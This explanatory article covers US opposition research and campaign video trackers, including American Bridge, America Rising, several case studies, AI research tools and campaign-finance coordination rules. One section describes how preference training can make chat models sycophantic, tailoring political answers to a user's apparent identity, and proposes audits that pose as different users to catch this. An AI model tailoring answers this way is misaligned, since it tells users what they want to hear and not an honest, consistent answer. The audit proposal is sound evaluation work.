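# Opposition research and campaign video trackers as a model for checking AI systems

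## What are opposition research and campaign trackers?

Opposition research is the practice of collecting information about a political opponent, mostly from public records and statements, to use against them. In the United States, the Democratic and Republican parties both employ full-time research directors, and campaigns, outside groups and private firms also do this work. Most of it consists of reading voting records, court files, financial disclosures, speeches and old press coverage. Researchers look for facts that voters may dislike and for places where a candidate's statements contradict the record or each other. The term sometimes also covers planted informants and whispering campaigns.

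Campaigns also research their own candidates, a practice called self-research, to find an awkward vote or an old lawsuit early and have an answer ready. The opposing campaign can find the same fact, but only the opponent has a reason to publish it. In the 1992 presidential race, Republicans reported spending $6 million investigating Bill Clinton, while Clinton's own campaign paid a private investigator more than $100,000 to look into allegations of womanizing.

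Opposition researchers usually produce a research book, a sourced file on one candidate's votes, statements, finances and weak points. Such a book can run to 500 pages, according to International Business Times' *Tracking Politicians*, and the Democratic group American Bridge 21st Century compiled 2,500 pages on Mitt Romney, the 2012 Republican presidential nominee. Books can resurface in later races. When Sarah Palin became the Republican candidate for vice president in 2008, a complete file on her appeared on the news site Politico. The staff of Tony Knowles, her Democratic opponent in the 2006 race for governor of Alaska, had compiled it.

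A tracker is a person whom a rival campaign or group pays to attend and record a candidate's appearances. Ballotpedia's *Presidential campaign trackers and opposition researchers* describes the aim as capturing anything offensive, off-brand or inconsistent. Most trackers are in their twenties and new to politics, and the job is duller than its reputation. One who followed the Republican presidential candidates around New Hampshire in 2011 and early 2012 told International Business Times that trackers mostly recorded policy remarks and very few famous gaffes. A remark about Social Security is of little use alone, but it becomes much more useful when it differs from one the candidate made the previous spring.

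Rapid response means getting material to reporters and the public within hours of an event, while it is still news. In January 2012 Romney said that he earned speakers' fees from time to time, "but not very much". An American Bridge tracker filmed the remark, as did several news outlets, but the group's staff in Washington already had the total, $374,327.62 over twelve months, in their research book. Within hours they were circulating a video that paired the remark with the figure, and the remark made the evening news that day.

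### History

For a long time, campaigns improvised opposition research one race at a time. In the 1970s Ken Khachigian, a speechwriter in the Nixon administration, suggested that Republicans keep standing files on people they might face later. In 1984 the Republican National Committee, which runs the party nationally, used computers to carry out the idea. It formed an Opposition Research Group with its own budget of $1.1 million. The group's staff gathered votes, speeches in the Congressional Record, press clippings, transcripts and campaign literature on eight Democratic presidential candidates, and the committee used the data to track its opponents' inconsistencies. The database grew to link information from Republicans in all 50 states, and senior staff could consult it aboard Air Force One while Ronald Reagan was president. By the 1988 campaign, dozens of the committee's researchers were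 working around the clock in three shifts.

All of that was text. If a candidate said something at a small event and no reporter wrote it down, the database had nothing to hold. Cameras changed this, though slowly, and an early case set two Democrats against each other. In 2002 Bob Casey Jr. and Ed Rendell were competing for the party's nomination for governor of Pennsylvania, and Casey's campaign sent Phil Press, aged 24, to follow Rendell with a video camera. Press spent six months behind Rendell's campaign bus, during which, WHYY's *Six months in enemy territory* recounts, a union member assaulted him and someone slashed his tyres. He also filmed Rendell falling asleep at an African-American Chamber of Commerce event, and a Pennsylvania newspaper put the nap on its front page. Rendell won the primary and the general election anyway. Four years later his re-election campaign hired Press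 to train a team of trackers to follow the next opponent. (International Business Times dates the first trackers to around 2004, which the Pennsylvania case shows to be slightly late.)

In 2006 a tracker filmed Senator George Allen of Virginia calling him by a racial slur. The Democratic National Committee then set up a systematic programme for filming Republican candidates. Its research director, Michael Gehrke, had started as a volunteer, taping opponents' events and searching courthouse records, and he cited the Allen recording when he asked supporters for money. On 28 November 2007 the committee announced FlipperTV, a service that let anyone download raw video of the leading Republican presidential candidates. The name played on "flip-flop", American slang for a reversal of position. Utne Reader's *With FlipperTV, Dems Democratize Attack Ads* (2007) reported that the committee hoped activists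 would cut the footage into their own attack advertisements. The American Prospect listed Iowa, New Hampshire and South Carolina among the places where Democratic operatives were filming. Because the video was raw, viewers could also see what came before and after a damaging sentence.

David Brock, who runs the media-watchdog group Media Matters for America, founded American Bridge 21st Century in November 2010. It is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. It also has an affiliated nonprofit. By July 2011 it had a dozen trackers in key states and 20 researchers in a Washington "war room", according to The New York Times' *Trailing G.O.P. With Cameras, Seeking Gaffes* (2011). Republicans also had trackers then, but they had not built a central video archive like the one Democrats were planning.

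American Bridge's contribution was mostly organisational. Its president, Rodell Mollineau, told International Business Times that nobody had previously combined tracking, research and communications in one operation. Tim Miller, a Republican strategist, more or less agreed. He described the older Republican model as "research guys in the basement" who wrote enormous books and passed them to a communications team, which passed them to an advertising team, with little contact between the three. American Bridge also let allied groups use its research and footage for free so they could spend their own money on advertisements. For the election cycle after 2012, it planned to have about 50 trackers in the field and 40 more people in Washington.

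Republicans decided to copy it. The Republican National Committee's *Growth & Opportunity Project* (2013), a review of the party's defeat in the 2012 election, has a short chapter headed "Define the D's Early and Track 'Em". It recommended that well-funded conservative groups hire activists to film Democratic incumbents and candidates constantly, and that Republicans store the video and "release it when it suits our candidates' needs". The chapter also called for an outside group devoted solely to research on Democrats, with a private archive and a public website for their embarrassing remarks.

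A party is unlikely to describe selective reporting (publishing only the findings that serve the publisher) more frankly than this in print. Democratic practice was similar. American Bridge's research and communications staff also went through the footage to decide what was usable, and kept the rest in a database for later.

The outside group, America Rising, appeared in the same week as the committee's review. Roll Call's *Republicans Launch Opposition Research Firm* (2013) reported that three Republican operatives launched it in March 2013: Matt Rhoades, who had managed Romney's campaign; Joe Pounder, who had just left his post as the committee's research director; and Miller, a former deputy communications director at the committee. A company would sell research and tracking to Republican campaigns, party committees and conservative advocacy groups, and a separate super PAC would handle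 rapid response, social media and digital advertising. The founders also planned to sell subscriptions to a library of tracking video. In Campaigns & Elections' *America Rising*, Miller said clients would get online files that staff could update as news broke, instead of the traditional binder. He disputed that Republicans had neglected tracking before, saying they had done it in a "patchwork, ad hoc" way.

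Each group expected the other party to supply the better material. Mollineau told Roll Call that American Bridge had found some of its best research in contested Republican primaries, where candidates took extreme positions for the party's base and then moved back for the general election. Miller predicted a "big divide" between what Democratic senators from conservative states, such as Mary Landrieu of Louisiana and Mark Pryor of Arkansas, would say in Washington and what they would say at home. Neither man offered a count, and both had an organisation to promote, but they described the same fault in politicians, that of changing the message when the audience changes.

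### The two groups in 2026

American Bridge is now a large advertiser as well as a research operation. In January 2026, American Bridge 21st Century (2026) announced that it was publishing research books on more than thirty Republican candidates online. In June it began a $50 million midterm advertising campaign targeting more than a dozen House and Senate races, many in Republican territory, according to ABC News' *Democratic group launches ad campaign to help flip control of Congress* (2026). It had announced plans to spend $140 million on the 2024 presidential election.

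America Rising has become much less visible. Its super PAC took in about $576,000 in 2022 and filed a termination report with the Federal Election Commission, the agency that oversees campaign finance, on 21 July 2023, according to Ballotpedia's *America Rising*. The company still operates, and in 2025 it was advertising research, video tracking and media monitoring to conservative clients. As a limited liability company, it does not have to publish its finances, so outsiders cannot tell how much business it does. The difference between $576,000 and $50 million is therefore not a reliable measure of the difference between the two operations.

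The company has a new owner and president, Matt Wall. He was previously deputy executive director of the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for Senate races, where he oversaw the research department among others, according to Maverick PAC's *Matt Wall*. The date of the sale is uncertain, but he probably arrived in January 2026. Some accounts give January 2025, but they rely on a Politico newsletter of 23 January 2026 that described Wall in a headline as "now leading" the firm, and a newsletter about job changes is unlikely to report one a year late. Wall told Politico that AI was the future of opposition research, although humans would still have to supply the political instinct.

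### Different answers for different users

AI chat models can fall into something like the two-audience habit without anyone intending it. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and its developer then trains it further on human approval. Usually, people compare two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developer adjusts the language model until the second model scores its answers highly. People often prefer answers that are accurate and clear, but they sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. A rater with strong views on gun control may prefer the answer that shares them, and may not notice when a pleasing answer is wrong. If raters reward agreement often enough, the training produces sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

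Identity tailoring is the form of this that most resembles campaign behaviour. It means changing a political or moral answer to suit who the user appears to be. Suppose that one user mentions a union meeting and another mentions running a small business, and both ask whether the minimum wage should rise. The model can reasonably pick different examples for them, but it is identity tailoring if it recommends a rise to the first and opposes one to the second. In 2007, Missouri Democrats accused Governor Matt Blunt, a Republican, of similar behaviour. According to Missouri Digital News' *Will you YouTube vote for me?*, they said their tracker had caught him talking about stem cell research one way in conservative parts of the state and in an "extremely different" way to business Republicans. Only someone who had been to both events could compare what he said. Mollineau and Miller both warned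 that politicians could no longer say one thing at the senior centre and another at the chamber of commerce, because a tracker would be at both. A person using a chat model sees only their own conversation, so somebody has to arrange a test to compare the answers it gives to different users.

Such a test would be an audit, which is a check of a person's, company's or system's conduct against a stated standard by someone other than the party checked. The auditor might pose as many different users, ask a model the same questions each time, and compare the answers. The auditor could be adversarial or independent. An adversarial auditor gains if the check finds the other party at fault. American Bridge and America Rising are both adversarial, and the obvious equivalent in the AI industry is a rival company, which may win customers when a competitor's model embarrasses its maker. An independent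 auditor, such as a university laboratory or a nonprofit evaluator with no model to sell, should gain nothing from either result.

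## How does a recording become a published contradiction?

Proving a contradiction takes two records, and a tracker usually brings back only one. The other is an earlier speech, interview or vote, which somebody must have kept and must find again while the new remark is still news. Most of the work between filming and publication is storing and finding these earlier records.

### Choosing targets and finding events

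Tracking groups choose whom to record partly by party and partly by which races are close and where a clip would stand out. In a podcast interview excerpted in American Bridge's *ICYMI* (2024), the group's president, Pat Dennis, explained why small races can be worth the effort. He said a damaging story about a presidential candidate is one of about fifteen that day, while one about a candidate for secretary of state, the official who runs elections in most states, might make up 30% of the news coverage of the whole race. American Bridge therefore tracks races down to the state legislative level. Arizona Agenda, a newsletter on state politics, reported that trackers in Arizona once kept mostly to candidates for governor or the US Senate but now also turn up in legislative and city races.

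The tracker then has to know where the candidate will be. Candidates' websites rarely list speaking events any more, so trackers need enough local knowledge to guess which party meeting or business lunch the candidate will attend next. American Bridge keeps an event calendar called TrackerBase, which it says covers "every event we have tracked or plan to track". Allied groups can subscribe to emailed reports on one target, or log in and search past and future reports on all their targets.

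### From the camera to the archive

According to Ballotpedia, Tim Miller of America Rising wanted each of his trackers to be "a fly on the wall" who stood at the back, caused no trouble and filmed as much as possible. But both sides also ask questions. Morning Consult's *COVID-19 Made It Harder to Campaign* noted that America Rising was known for peppering candidates with unflattering questions. An American Bridge job advertisement in Arizona listed "organizing bird-dogging volunteers" among the duties. Bird-dogging means sending people to events to press a candidate on a chosen subject.

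Trackers miss some of what candidates say. The New York Times reported that at a New Hampshire parade in July 2011, an American Bridge tracker had set up at the main stage when Mitt Romney gave an impromptu speech elsewhere. Hosts also turn trackers away. Two who came to a Yavapai County Democrats event in Arizona asked the organiser to throw them out on camera so that they could show their bosses and get on with their day, and he did. Online events made access easier during the pandemic, since one tracker could cover two meetings at opposite ends of a state. But any such archive is incomplete, so the lack of a damaging clip is weak evidence that a candidate has been consistent.

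In Marketplace's *A day in the life of a campaign tracker* (2012), an American Bridge tracker who had covered more than 200 events in 15 months described the routine as mostly driving and waiting and, on good days, "furiously typing up a transcript". A few years earlier, trackers had mailed their tapes to headquarters. In May 2012, this tracker filmed Steve King, a Republican congressman from Iowa, comparing immigrants to dogs at a town hall meeting, then uploaded the footage through a phone on the drive to the next event, and the clip was on YouTube before the tracker or King got there.

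The footage ends up in the Vault, American Bridge's searchable archive, which holds everything the trackers film and whatever the group's media monitors capture. The monitors can matter as much as the trackers. A monitor watching local television caught Todd Akin, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Missouri in 2012, talking about "legitimate rape". Each item in the Vault includes details of the candidate, a summary of the event, the date and a transcript, which software now produces. The transcript is probably the most useful part, because a researcher can search it for "Social Security" in a second. By 2014 the footage would have taken a year to watch, according to The Week's *Inside the dark and dirty world of oppo research*. The date and event summary matter too, because without them nobody can say later who was in the room.

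Staff often cannot tell which remarks will be useful later. In July 2011 the tracker who wrote for Marketplace filmed Michele Bachmann, then a Republican presidential candidate, telling a rally in South Carolina that 47 percent of Americans paid no taxes. A couple of newspapers reported it. More than a year later Romney made the same figure a national story, and American Bridge had an early Republican use of it on tape. Archives also preserve material that candidates later delete. Dennis said in another of American Bridge's *ICYMI* (2024) pages that some Republican candidates began removing material from their websites after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, and that the group responded by posting everything it had on every Republican's abortion record. The group still holds hundreds of thousands of unpublished pages.

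When a candidate says something new, researchers search the archive and the research book for earlier statements and votes on the subject. If they find a mismatch, they should then check that the clip shows what it appears to show. This check has failed publicly at least once. The group can then offer the clip to a reporter, post it on social media or save it for an advertisement. Going through a reporter is slower but adds a second check, if the reporter does one. According to Arizona Agenda, a good outlet independently verifies whatever a campaign gives it.

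### Chris Christie and the contraception ruling

At the end of June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops. The ruling allowed companies with only a few owners to refuse to cover contraception in their employees' health insurance if the owners objected on religious grounds. The next day, the business channel CNBC asked Chris Christie, the Republican governor of New Jersey and a likely candidate for president in 2016, whether the court had decided correctly. "Who knows?" he replied. He argued that an executive has to live with the court's rulings, and asked why he should give an opinion on whether the judges were right.

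A week later reporters tried again, asking Christie what the decision would mean locally. "It's just not something I'm all that concerned about," he told them, according to the Press Herald. He had also avoided specifics on immigration and Israel that summer. His chief political adviser, Mike DuHaime, objected that critics were picking out a few occasions when Christie had merely said he hadn't thought about something and was moving on.

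Later in July Christie went to Iowa, which votes early in the presidential primaries, to campaign for the state's Republican governor. At a restaurant meet-and-greet in Marion, a man asked him about the case. "Do I support the Supreme Court's decision in the Hobby Lobby case? I do," Christie said. According to the fuller exchange in Talking Points Memo, the man then asked whether Christie supported the company's position on birth control for its employees. Christie began to say that he had just said he supported the case, then broke off and greeted other people.

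An American Bridge tracker had filmed the conversation, and the group sent the video to HuffPost. HuffPost's article set the Iowa answer beside the earlier CNBC interview it contradicted, and added that Christie had criticised the Supreme Court before, when it struck down part of a federal law against recognising same-sex marriages. Talking Points Memo and The Hill's *Christie backs Hobby Lobby ruling* also carried the story. All three named American Bridge as the source of the video and identified it as a Democratic group. The questioner, Pete Clancy, a social studies teacher from Cedar Rapids, wrote to HuffPost that he had been following the case and thought the question important.

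Christie's two statements do not directly contradict each other, because he first refused to answer and then answered, and he never said that the ruling was wrong. But his reason for refusing on CNBC is inconsistent with what he did elsewhere. If an executive has no business judging the court's decisions, he had none in Marion or when he attacked the marriage ruling.

The Week's interpretation was that Christie dodged the question in a Democratic-leaning state and then answered it in Iowa to please conservatives. That is plausible, and David Redlawsk, a Rutgers University pollster, had already told the Press Herald that Christie seemed to be avoiding issues with a presidential run in mind. But the first refusal was on national television, where Iowans could also see it, and the two events happened at different times. DuHaime's explanation also fits if Christie made up his mind between them.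 The best evidence would have been his next answer in New Jersey, because a second refusal there would have been hard to explain except by the audience.

American Bridge kept the clip without needing to settle this, and The Week expected the group to send it out again two years later, when Christie would be courting women and independents.

### Jeanne Shaheen and the 1987 video

America Rising's clip of Jeanne Shaheen, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, came from the same election season. In a debate that autumn, her Republican challenger, Scott Brown, said "she's against nuclear". *Jeanne Shaheen Lied About Her Nuclear Energy Record*, an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, quotes her reply: "No I'm not. Where did you get that?" Brown said she had tried in the late 1980s to stop the Seabrook nuclear plant from operating, and she denied that too.

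America Rising quickly tweeted an old clip in which Shaheen appeared to oppose nuclear power. The state's Republicans sent out a press release accusing her of lying, with a video of her calling nuclear power dangerous. NECN's *New Hampshire U.S. Senate Candidates Still Clashing Over Tuesday’s Debate* dated that video to 1987, and America Rising's clip was probably the same footage. Shaheen answered the next day that she had voted for nuclear power as a member of the Senate's energy committee. She added that if Brown wanted to debate what happened 30 years ago, she was happy to discuss what he had been doing then, and said, "I think he was modeling." A week before the election, Brown visited the Seabrook nuclear plant, partly to draw attention to her past criticism of it, according to NHPR's *Shaheen Campaigns On Funding For Start-Ups, Brown Visits Seabrook Nuclear Plant* (2014).

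The video is good evidence of what Shaheen thought about nuclear power in 1987 but almost no evidence of what she thought in 2014. Her Senate votes are a much better guide to her later view. The video therefore does little to support Brown's original charge, which was about her current position. It does more to undermine her campaign's reply, which, according to the Free Beacon, was that her position had not changed at all. The Week reported her as saying that she was *never* against nuclear power. If that had been her answer to Brown's first charge, the clip would have refuted it outright, but she said "No I'm not," which covers only her view at the time.

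The Shaheen case shows a change over 27 years, and people are allowed to change their minds in that time. Nothing in it suggests that she told different groups of voters different things. Opposition researchers tend to treat changing a position over time and tailoring it to an audience as the same fault. The Marketplace tracker, for instance, mentioned candidates who change positions "depending on who they're speaking to" in the same sentence as candidates who moderate over a campaign, and described video as the best proof of dishonesty. Two dated statements are enough to show a change over time, though the politician can fairly point to whatever happened in between. But to show tailoring, a researcher needs answers to the same question, given at nearly the same time to different listeners. Trackers rarely get these because they cannot choose when a candidate speaks, and they cannot choose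 the subject unless someone like Clancy asks the right question.

### What AI has added

For most of this history, the matching depended on people's memories or on having enough staff. In 2014, when officials released 16,000 emails from an investigation connected with Scott Walker, the Republican governor of Wisconsin, American Bridge's president planned to have 30 people go through them for a couple of hours.

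American Bridge 21st Century now offers software for this kind of reading as part of Research Books, the website where it put its files online in January. The group said it was starting with 37 candidates, though its announcement names only 36. A tool called Research Agent searches the group's databases and writes a summary with links to the original sources. Users can also connect their own chatbot through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets an AI model query an outside database, or download Word files. American Bridge has since released research on Republican candidates for attorney general in seven states.

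According to the announcement, American Bridge connected chatbots to its files because chatbots on their own "hallucinate, misunderstand context", and it says that direct access has fixed this. Part of that claim has some independent support. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on claims from the archive of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, and found that they did well when they could consult a curated database of fact-checks. The paper advised caution about relying on commercial chatbots without one.

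This carries over only partly, because PolitiFact checks politicians of both parties, while Research Books covers one party's candidates and exists to defeat them. A chatbot connected to Research Books may report the files accurately and still give a lopsided picture of a candidate, because it cannot retrieve favourable votes that nobody added. The study also left out PolitiFact's 298 "Flip-O-Meter" items, which rate changes of position, so it did not test contradictions.

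Civly, a newer company, concentrates on speed. Its founder, Dan Barkhuff, is a former Navy officer who also started an anti-Trump super PAC. He told Campaigns & Elections, in *How a Startup is Using AI to Streamline Opposition Research*, that the software searches property and criminal records, campaign finance data and social media histories in minutes. When an opponent posts on X, the software can find the post and write a script for an attack ad almost at once. Customers can limit its sources to major newspapers or allow others, including blogs. Barkhuff said that Civly gives a source for everything it finds, but neither he nor American Bridge's announcement gave an error rate.

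Both products serve opponents of Donald Trump. RivalMind AI, which automates candidate dossiers, broadly does too. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* listed it in October 2025 among tools on the Democratic side. But Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that Republican campaigns were taking up AI faster than Democratic ones. It also reported that the Democratic National Committee had barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, the two chatbots named in American Bridge's announcement, although it allowed Google's Gemini. Republican firms may well be using similar research tools without advertising them.

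### How well can software find contradictions?

The most direct test comes from Sagimbayeva, Bahçeci and Weber (2025), in *Misleading through Inconsistency*. They collected 698 pairs of short political statements, mostly from German and Swiss websites that help voters compare parties, and paid people to label each pair as unrelated, consistent or inconsistent. Inconsistent pairs had three grades:

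- A *surface contradiction* is visible from the wording alone, as when a party supports another party and also says it will never work with it.
- A *factual inconsistency* takes some knowledge of the world. Promising extensive social benefits and lower taxes for everyone is an example, since benefits usually cost money, although a government could borrow.
- An *indirect inconsistency* is a clash of values. A party might vote for stricter data privacy while working on very precise targeted advertising.

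At least five people labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. The researchers scored language models against the majority labels using the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They scored individual people the same way, comparing each person with the majority of the others. They also estimated the best score anyone could reach given how much people disagree, by resampling the labels to simulate new groups of annotators.

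| | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.3 70B | One person | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any inconsistency | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Surface contradiction | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Factual inconsistency | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Indirect inconsistency | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.59 |

The 2024 models were about as good as one person at noticing an inconsistency, and both were poor at naming its kind. Much stronger models have appeared since, so current software probably does better. But better models can't do much to raise the ceiling on accuracy, because it comes from people disagreeing about the answers. The annotators' vote tied on about 16% of the pairs, and people who were accidentally given the same pair twice sometimes changed their answer, most often from factual to indirect.

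The exercise was also easier than a tracker's job because annotators and models had to assume that the same speaker had made both statements on the same day. This removes the difficulty in the Shaheen case and in one of the researchers' own examples, the German Green party, which dropped its long opposition to arms exports after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A program that ignores dates would flag the Greens as readily as a politician who said both things on the same day.

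The other simplification is that somebody had already paired the statements. An archive of *n* statements contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a candidate with 1,000 recorded statements has 499,500. If the statements fall evenly into 20 topics, comparing only those on the same topic leaves 24,500 pairs, which software can check. But suppose that one pair in a thousand is a real contradiction and that the program wrongly flags 1% of the others. The program would then find at most 25 real contradictions and flag about 245 false ones. Real contradictions seem to be rare. Sagimbayeva and colleagues first searched for them online by hand, but found so few for the effort that they made most of their inconsistent pairs in other ways, such as matching a statement with a comment from a party that opposed it.

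False alarms on this scale have already appeared outside politics. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) used language models to look for contradictions in ten privacy policies. The models flagged 120, of which the researchers accepted 18, or 15%, after checking by hand. An older specialised program had flagged five, none of them real, so the language models were still an improvement. But no genuine contradiction turned up under every combination of model and prompt, so a single run could easily miss some. Privacy policies are more formal than campaign speeches, so the 15% may not carry over, but it does suggest that someone has to read the results before publication.

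Joe Pounder, a co-founder of America Rising, expects this division of labour to last for a while. In Campaigns & Elections' *From the War Room to AI*, he predicted that software would take over the rote work and leave researchers to work out how the findings fit together. He wrote that software does not "just yet" detect "tone, intention, or context the way a seasoned researcher can". Pounder runs a firm that sells the services of seasoned researchers, so he has a business interest in that view. Still, the 2014 cases mostly depended on context. A program could easily match Shaheen's debate answer with the 1987 video, but it would also have to notice that Brown had asked about her current position and that she had cast votes on the subject since the video.

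## Who pays for the watching, and what does the law allow?

Most of the cost of opposition research is wages. American Bridge spent $20.9 million in the 2018 election cycle, and most of it went to employees, including the researchers, according to FactCheck.org's *American Bridge 21st Century/AB PAC*. Only about $25,000 went to independent expenditures, which are ads for or against a candidate that a group buys without the campaign's involvement. These groups have to pay their staff even in months when no damaging clip turns up. American Bridge relies on donors for that money, while America Rising relies mainly on customers.

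### Donors and clients

American Bridge gets most of its money from wealthy Democrats and labour unions. The Week reported that the group budgeted $18 million for the 2014 cycle and had more than 80 employees, about half of them trackers. Its donors at the time included the billionaires George Soros and Tom Steyer. In the 2018 cycle two sisters, Deborah Simon and Cynthia Simon Skjodt, gave $1 million each.

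A super PAC must report its donors, but these can include nonprofits that do not have to name their own donors, so the reports do not always show where the money originally came from. By the end of July 2024, the super PAC American Bridge had raised roughly $51.7 million for that election cycle, including almost $10.9 million from an affiliated nonprofit of this kind.

America Rising's company sells the same archive to many clients, which in 2014 included the National Republican Senatorial Committee, according to Ballotpedia. The Week put America Rising's budget for that cycle at roughly $10 million and its staff at nearly 70. The founders put the budget at $10 million to $15 million. The separate super PAC took donations, and Common Dreams (2017), a left-wing news site, named the hedge-fund founder Paul Singer as America Rising's largest reported donor.

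American Bridge's recent totals are much larger, but they mostly reflect its move into advertising. It raised nearly $76 million for the 2020 cycle and spent about $51 million of that on independent expenditures against Donald Trump. The super PAC, whose registered name has been AB PAC since 2019, took in $24.3 million from January through July 2026, spent $20.3 million and had $5.3 million left (AB PAC, 2026). Most of the $50 million planned for the advertising campaign it began in June was therefore still unspent. This does not show that the plan fell short, because campaigns do much of their spending in the autumn. The July figures also combine advertising with research.

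### What counts as coordination

Federal law limits how much anyone can give a candidate, and a super PAC may give a candidate nothing. If a super PAC could plan its advertisements with a campaign, these limits would mean very little, so the law treats the cost of a coordinated advertisement as a gift to the campaign. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) applies a three-part test, which it explains in the FEC's *Coordinated communications*. Someone other than the candidate or party must pay for the advertisement. Its content must qualify, for example by naming a Senate candidate and running in that candidate's state within 90 days of the election. And the people involved must have dealt with each other in at least one of these ways:

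- The campaign or party asked for the advertisement, suggested it, or agreed when the payer suggested it.
- The campaign or party had a material part in decisions about its content, audience, timing or placement.
- The payer learned about the campaign's plans or needs in a substantial discussion, and that information mattered to the advertisement.
- The payer hired a vendor that had worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days, and the vendor used or passed on important information from that work.
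- Someone who had worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days did the same.

The test covers advertisements that outsiders pay for. A campaign that buys a research book from America Rising at the normal price receives no gift, and can discuss the book with the company as it would with any supplier. The company has to charge because free access would be an illegal corporate contribution, according to DeSmog's *America Rising*. American Bridge would have the same problem if it privately gave a campaign a free file. But it can share files with other super PACs, because the rule covers dealings with candidates and parties, not planning among outside groups.

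The shared-vendor test could still cause trouble for a company that sells the same file to a campaign and then to an outside group. Under the regulation, in eCFR's *What is a "coordinated communication"?*, the information a vendor must not pass on includes material it used earlier in serving the candidate. But the test applies only if the outside group hired the vendor to create, produce or distribute the advertisement, and a research firm can say it did none of these. The firm must also have provided the campaign with one of nine listed services. The list doesn't name research, although "consulting" might cover it. A vendor can also protect itself with a firewall, a written policy that stops staff working for the outside group from exchanging information with those working for the campaign.

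The regulation also exempts public information, which is probably the most useful protection for opposition researchers. The exemption covers news articles, speeches, interviews and anything on a public website. The FEC requires the payer to show that the information came from such a source. A friendly super PAC can easily show this once a party has posted its research online.

Both parties have used the exception for years. In Roll Call's *Parties publish dirty laundry so the right people can air it* (2020), the election analyst Nathan Gonzales described more than a dozen research books on the website of the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), the party's House campaign arm. One was a 95-page file on Claire Chase, a Republican candidate in New Mexico, whose key finding was that she was a lobbyist. The committee posted it on 26 March 2020. On 26 May, a Democratic outside group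 that could not legally coordinate with the committee ran an advertisement calling her a lobbyist. House Republicans used the site DemocratFacts.org, where they often posted talking points and votes instead of whole books. Staff in both parties checked the other side's pages every day.

American Bridge's open archive has the same legal advantage. The Sunlight Foundation's *A bridge too far?* (2015) called the reports on American Bridge's website "fair game" for candidates' committees. American Bridge posted 1,043 pages on Trump before the 2020 election, according to Viral Trends Report's *How a Democratic heavyweight is using AI in the midterms* (2026), which reproduces a Politico article. Pat Dennis gave a different reason for publishing the 2026 files. He said that many voters now get political news from podcasts, influencers and group chats, and that research is useless if people cannot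 find it.

The exception does not cover requests or suggestions, but some of what parties post looks a lot like them. By September 2026 the DCCC had pages on 55 House races, with advice on which voters to target and where and when to advertise, according to Electoral-Vote.com's *The DCCC Has Given Super PACs Detailed Plans* (2026). The site, which openly favours Democrats, assumed Republicans did the same but could not find their page. The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants tighter rules, calls posting such instructions "redboxing" and regards it as open coordination.

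Groups that break the rules have had little reason to expect a penalty. The Campaign Legal Center reported in *The Illusion of Independence* (2023) that the FEC had not penalised any campaign or outside spending group for an illegally coordinated advertisement since 2010. The commission did get $187,500 from a corporation in 2021 over a coordinated expenditure, but Justice Department investigators had uncovered the facts. The Juneau Independent reported in September 2026 that the commission had lacked a quorum for more than a year and could not act on complaints.

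The courts have sometimes been stricter than the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Correct the Record, originally an arm of American Bridge, split off in 2015 and worked openly with Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, recounted that the group relied on an exemption for unpaid material on the internet. The Campaign Legal Center alleged that the group had spent close to $6 million on coordinated help, including opposition research. The court ruled that the FEC had stretched the exemption "beyond lawful limits", according to Bloomberg Law's *Clinton Campaign Case to Prompt Review of Disclosure Exemption*.

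In NRSC v. FEC, decided on 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates, as the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains. A party whose researchers find a damaging vote can now plan an advertisement about it with the candidate and pay the whole bill. The ruling left other restrictions on coordinated spending in place, according to Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination*, so parties still have a reason to publish research for super PACs.

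### The 2014 Senate race in Alaska

In 2014 Dan Sullivan, a Republican, was trying to unseat Mark Begich, a Democratic senator and former mayor of Anchorage. In late August, Sullivan's campaign sent out an email with two paragraphs about a $17 million deficit the city faced after Begich left office. Two weeks later, the Republican outside group Crossroads GPS launched a television advertisement attacking Begich's record as mayor. The Anchorage Daily News (2014) reported that the advertisement's five-page supporting document contained the same two paragraphs, down to the indentation. America Rising had supplied them to both the campaign and Crossroads GPS.

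Craig Holman of Public Citizen, a liberal-leaning group that lobbies for tighter campaign finance rules, said, "This is coordination." He argued that only the FEC's definition kept it from counting as such. Tim Miller of America Rising replied that each client paid for the research and decided separately how to use it, and that "nobody is discussing how they want to deploy that information". He saw no sense in every group hiring its own 23-year-old to do the same work. He said his firm kept a firewall between staff serving campaigns and staff serving outside groups. Larry Noble, a former general counsel of the FEC, pointed out that the commission would take a firm's word that it had such a firewall.

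Begich's side had similar connections. His campaign shared a law firm and a digital strategy firm with Senate Majority PAC, which provided almost all the money for the super PAC supporting him. Both candidates had also posted video of themselves for no apparent purpose, and friendly groups then used it in advertisements. The newspaper found no sign that anyone had broken the rules.

Miller's defence is legally reasonable, because matching paragraphs show that two groups used the same file but not that they planned anything together. Holman's objection better describes the result, because a shared archive can keep a campaign and its allies on the same message without a conversation. It can also mislead voters about the evidence. Someone who read Sullivan's email and then checked the Crossroads document might have thought that two organisations had looked into the deficit, when both were repeating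 America Rising's research, including any mistakes in it.

### Limits on collecting material

Trackers need to know the recording laws of each state they work in. Federal law and most states let people record conversations they take part in. About a dozen states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, require everyone's consent, though generally only for conversations that the speakers could reasonably expect to be private. A tracker can usually film a speech at a public rally because it isn't private, but secretly recording a candidate's quiet conversation with a donor could be a crime.

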